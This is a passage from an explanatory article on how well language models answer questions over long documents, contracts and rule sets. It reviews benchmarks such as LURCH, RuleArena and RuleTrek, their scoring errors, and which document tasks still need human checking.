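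For each question, the researchers marked the evidence, meaning the passages that support the answer. They then measured three properties. Let *L* be the length of the text in tokens, *S* the total length of the evidence, and *H* the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last.

**Evidence scope** is the share of the text that is evidence:

Scope = S / L

**Evidence dispersion** is the share of the other text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence:

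Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

**Reasoning depth** is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps from the evidence to the answer. Looking up two films' release years counts as one step because neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing the years adds a second.

Take a made-up supply contract of 10,000 tokens. Tokens 1,001–1,100 set a price of $10 per unit. Tokens 4,001–4,200 lower it to $9 for orders above 200 units. An amendment at tokens 8,901–9,000 raises that threshold to 400. What does an order of 300 units cost?

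The evidence is 100 + 200 + 100 = 400 tokens long and stretches over 8,000 tokens, so

Scope = 400 / 10,000 = 4%

Dispersion = (8,000 − 400) / (10,000 − 400) ≈ 0.79

The depth is three because the model must look up the three terms, work out that the $10 price applies, and multiply to get $3,000. A model that overlooks the amendment will answer $2,700. If the same three passages lay within tokens 1,001–1,600, the scope would still be 4%, but the dispersion would fall to about 0.02.

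In LURCH, the median scope is only 0.66%, and 65% of the questions have a depth of two or more. Depth is the least certain of the three measures because a language model worked out the steps. A second model produced the same depth for 65.6% of the questions.

### How much the three measures matter

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open-weight Qwen models, asking each model every question three times. The average score was about 85%. The table shows how the predicted score changes when one property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile for its source and the others stay the same.

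| Property | Change in score (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.1 | −3.1 to −1.2 |
| Text length | −1.7 | −2.5 to −0.8 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 | −2.4 to −0.9 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.4 |

The figure for depth understates its effect because the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are the same in eight of the 17 sources. In the other nine, greater depth lowers the score by about three points.

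Added length lowers scores more when the evidence is scattered or there is a lot of it. The same increase in length lowers the score by 2.0 points when dispersion is high and by 1.1 when it is low. The loss is 1.6 points when scope, the amount of evidence, is high and 0.8 when it is low. A two-point loss is small, and only 0.9 points more than the loss at low dispersion, although the paper describes the decline with scattered evidence as sharp.

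The effects are larger when combined. Models scored 3.6 points above a source's average on its questions with little evidence, all close together, and 2.9 points below it on those with a lot of widely scattered evidence. Still, a question's source predicts the score much better than the three measures do. A financial calculation and a question about a novel differ in many ways that these measures don't capture.

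The study also shows only an association between how much evidence a question needs and how well models score. A question that needs more evidence may also have a longer answer, with more chances to get part of it wrong. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher on questions that needed more evidence.

These drops are far smaller than those on PredicateLongBench, the random-word test in which scattered near-misses cut one model's score from 97% to 1%. Real documents have headings, topics and familiar wording that help a model find the right place. But LURCH may also be easier because of how its questions were selected. Where a source didn't mark its evidence, the researchers kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash could answer it from the relevant passages alone in all three attempts. That removed many questions that are hard even after a model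 has found the right passages, so the 85% average probably overstates how well these models would do on a company's own documents.

### Counting across research papers

One LURCH source, SciTrek, requires models to count, sort and compare information across several complete research papers. It provides the study's clearest sign that the failures seen on synthetic tests can also be severe on real texts.

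Qin and colleagues divided each source's questions into three groups by dispersion and three by depth. In SciTrek, models scored 14.7 points lower on questions in the highest group for both than on questions in the lowest group for both. Across the other sources, the gap was 4.1 points.

In SciTrek, models scored 12.6 points lower on questions that needed many steps than on those that needed few when the evidence was scattered, but about the same when it was clustered. A likely reason is that an item missed early spoils the later steps, as in the link-following test GraphWalks. Models show a similar weakness on Oolong's counting questions, which involve short messages.

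The hardest group contains only about 142 SciTrek questions, and the paper gives no margin of error for the 14.7-point gap. The direction of the gap is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

CorpusQA, another source, requires calculations over whole collections of documents. It supplies only 99 of the questions, and Qin and colleagues don't report a separate score for it. The full version of CorpusQA goes up to 10 million tokens, about ten times the largest context windows of current models, so a model would have to search or split the text before answering.

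### Rules with conditions and exceptions

Policies, contracts and regulations are also hard because a short passage can change the meaning of one far away. *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) tested this with 652 pages of UK government guidance. In one question, Ann asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment after her husband's death. The answer is yes if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, but it may be no if another close relative of her husband's is in work. Ann doesn't say whether either condition applies, so a good answer has to give both.

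The best model in 2021 answered 64.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 62.2% for always answering "yes". When models also had to give the conditions on their answers, they scored highest if they never gave any conditions. The pages average only 1,358 tokens, so length was not the main problem.

Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RuleArena*, gave models up to 20,000 tokens of real rules and asked them to work out airline baggage fees, judge whether basketball trades were legal, and calculate US income tax. One baggage problem involves a bag that measures 36 × 14 × 14 inches and weighs 98 pounds:

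1. The dimensions add up to 64 inches. This is over the 62-inch limit, for a fee of $30.
2. The weight is over 70 pounds, for a fee of $200.
3. When a bag is both too large and too heavy, only the higher fee applies, so the extra charge is $200.
4. The passenger also pays the ordinary fee for checking the bag, which depends on the route, the cabin and how many other bags there are.

Models often missed the third rule and charged $230. The table shows how often two models gave the right final answer without a worked example.

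| Task | GPT-4o, easiest | GPT-4o, hardest | o1-preview, easiest | o1-preview, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 2% | 0% | 54% | 21% |
| Basketball trades | 40% | 24% | 44% | 24% |
| Income tax | 42% | 0% | 72% | 19% |

GPT-4o did most of the individual baggage calculations correctly but applied only about 55–62% of the relevant rules. Models most often missed rules that apply only in certain cases. In basketball, they also confused similar rules, such as two salary exceptions for teams above and below the league's spending cap.

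### Current results on tax and regulations

Small models now do much better on the tax problems than the best model of 2024, and some of their remaining apparent failures were due to a mistake in the answer key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) found that the program used to produce the key did not apply the tax form's instruction to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative number. In one case, the program carried −$1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer actually owed $703.

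The correction changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. Scores rose from 241 to 261 (87%) for GPT-6 Luna, from 209 to 224 (75%) for Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 195 to 220 (73%) for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. In 2024, o1-preview averaged about 40% over the three difficulty levels, scored with the faulty key.

A worse error affected 96 tax questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests. The scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. After Xiao and Cai fixed this and a smaller fault in how the program handled zero, the number of accepted answers from each of the same three models rose from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91. The test accepts amounts within about 10% of the correct one, which is too lenient for an actual tax return.

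Haiku 5.5 scored 58.6% on 285 ConditionalQA questions, but this score is hard to interpret because some of the reference answers are wrong. One question asks who can go with a worker to a grievance meeting "other than a colleague and her trade union representative", but the answer key lists both.

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. Its 240 tasks pair real rule documents with invented cases, and the facts of each case are spread over several files, such as spreadsheets, logs and messages. The agent can search the files and run code. A wrong answer scores zero, and a right one scores up to 100 depending on the quality of its reasoning, so the percentage of right answers is at least as high as the average score.

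GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest of the 11 models, at 55.3. Its score rose to 60.4 when the researchers gave it the relevant rules and told it how they depend on each other.

| Subject | Average number of rules per task | Sol, from the original documents | Sol, given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 12.2 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| Games | 5.6 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| Software policies | 7.7 | 59.3 | 68.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 47.8 | 56.8 |
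| Procurement standards | 8.7 | 26.9 | 43.1 |
| PostgreSQL (database software) | 13.9 | 25.5 | 25.2 |

Each subject has only 30 to 48 tasks, so these scores are rough. They suggest that finding the right rules is a large part of the difficulty in procurement, while nearly all the difficulty in PostgreSQL is in applying them.

Tasks with more rules were harder overall. The 11 models averaged 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules and 23.6 on those with 14 or more. But the number of rules doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because tax tasks have more rules than most and the highest scores. Models may know tax rules well from training, and the tax files include material from working tax calculators, which could also help.

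Yuan and colleagues attribute 54.9% of Sol's failures to choosing the wrong rules despite having the relevant evidence. But giving Sol the right rules raised its score by only five points. Many of these attempts would probably have gone wrong later anyway, and the 54.9% figure doesn't reflect later errors because the researchers classified each failure by its first decisive error.

The researchers did not test any Claude models or GPT-6 Astra, but Sol scores within about a point of Astra on ShellBench's personal tasks. The result is therefore a fair indication of what strong models could do in autumn 2026.

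### Exceptions to exceptions

Some rules have an exception that itself has an exception. A company might require a manager's approval for purchases above $1,000 but waive that requirement for approved suppliers, unless the purchase is software. A $1,500 software license from an approved supplier would then need approval.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this structure with an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 cases correctly. The researchers ran the other seven cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times, so retrying would not have helped. In every error, it rejected someone who qualified. When prompted to consider each exemption separately, the model made four of these errors instead of seven, but it also made 20 errors in which it accepted someone who did not qualify.

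By April, the model offered under the same name gave only one wrong answer in 68, with no announced change. The improvement is welcome, but a company that had tested the model in March could no longer rely on its own test results. Simpson and colleagues recommend having a model turn the rules into a program, which people check once and which then gives the same answer every time. Their company sells such a system. In a separate test, the program and GPT-5.4 both got all 20 insurance cases right, so the program's main advantage there would be consistency.

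### Contracts with unusual terms

Models have learned what contracts usually contain, which helps with standard documents and may cause errors with unusual ones. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether six models could identify a hidden clause in each of 119 contracts from 2026. They were right 87% of the time, with individual models scoring between 84% and 92%. They did best on documents that follow a template, scoring 98% on promissory notes and 95% on credit agreements.

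The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market practice. In the five contracts that all six models got wrong, the clause did the opposite. Having a second model check the first would not have caught those five errors.

This is a test of prediction, and a model that can see an unusual clause would probably do much better. But the bias could still matter in a long contract. If a model misses an amendment, it may assume the usual term applies, and its answer will look normal.

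### Right answers with the wrong reasons

A score for correct answers can hide faulty reasoning. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that should be rejected because it isn't covered. One answer cites the lack of coverage, while another cites a missed deadline that a valid waiver had removed. Both correctly reject the claim, but the second would mislead the claimant, and its reasoning would wrongly reject a late claim that was covered and had the same waiver.

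When six models answered correctly on policies, contracts, regulations and basketball trades, an average of 40.2% of those answers didn't give all the required grounds, with a range of 24.8% to 76.7% across models. An answer can fail this standard by leaving out a condition that wasn't needed to reach the result, so the 40.2% includes many answers that are incomplete but not mistaken. All six models come from the Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families, so the figure may not apply to Claude, Gemini or GPT-6.

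*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on 300 questions about renting a home in New South Wales. Without safeguards, 82.3% of the answers were accurate, but legal experts judged only 58.7% trustworthy. The rest cited law that didn't apply, made unsupported claims, or answered when the model should have asked for a missing fact. Adding checks on the sources and on whether to answer raised the trustworthy share to 82.3%, while accuracy rose by less than two points. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. They do show that a company measuring only accuracy could miss most of the benefit of such checks.

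### Which document jobs still need checking?

Current models can reliably find a term stated in one place, such as the notice period in one of a company's 80 supplier contracts. The model can quote the clause, so an employee can check it in seconds. The best models score above 96% on MRCR, which requires picking out one passage among several similar ones in a much longer text.

Models are close to reliable at routine calculations under familiar rules. A small model scored 87% on the tax problems, which is too low for returns that nobody reviews, but the strongest models would probably do better. Reviewers should first check the rules that apply only in some cases, because models have missed those most often.

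A person still needs to review a model's decisions about which of many company rules apply, especially when one rule overrides another. The reviewer should ask the model for the rule, the fact that triggers it and any exception it considered, because checking only a yes or no would mean doing the whole job again. Contracts with unusual or amended terms need the same care.

Lists and totals across all 80 contracts also need checking, even when each contract is easy to read, because a list of the contracts that renew automatically doesn't show which ones the model missed. A table with one row per contract, each quoting the renewal clause, is easier to check because a skipped contract will have no row.
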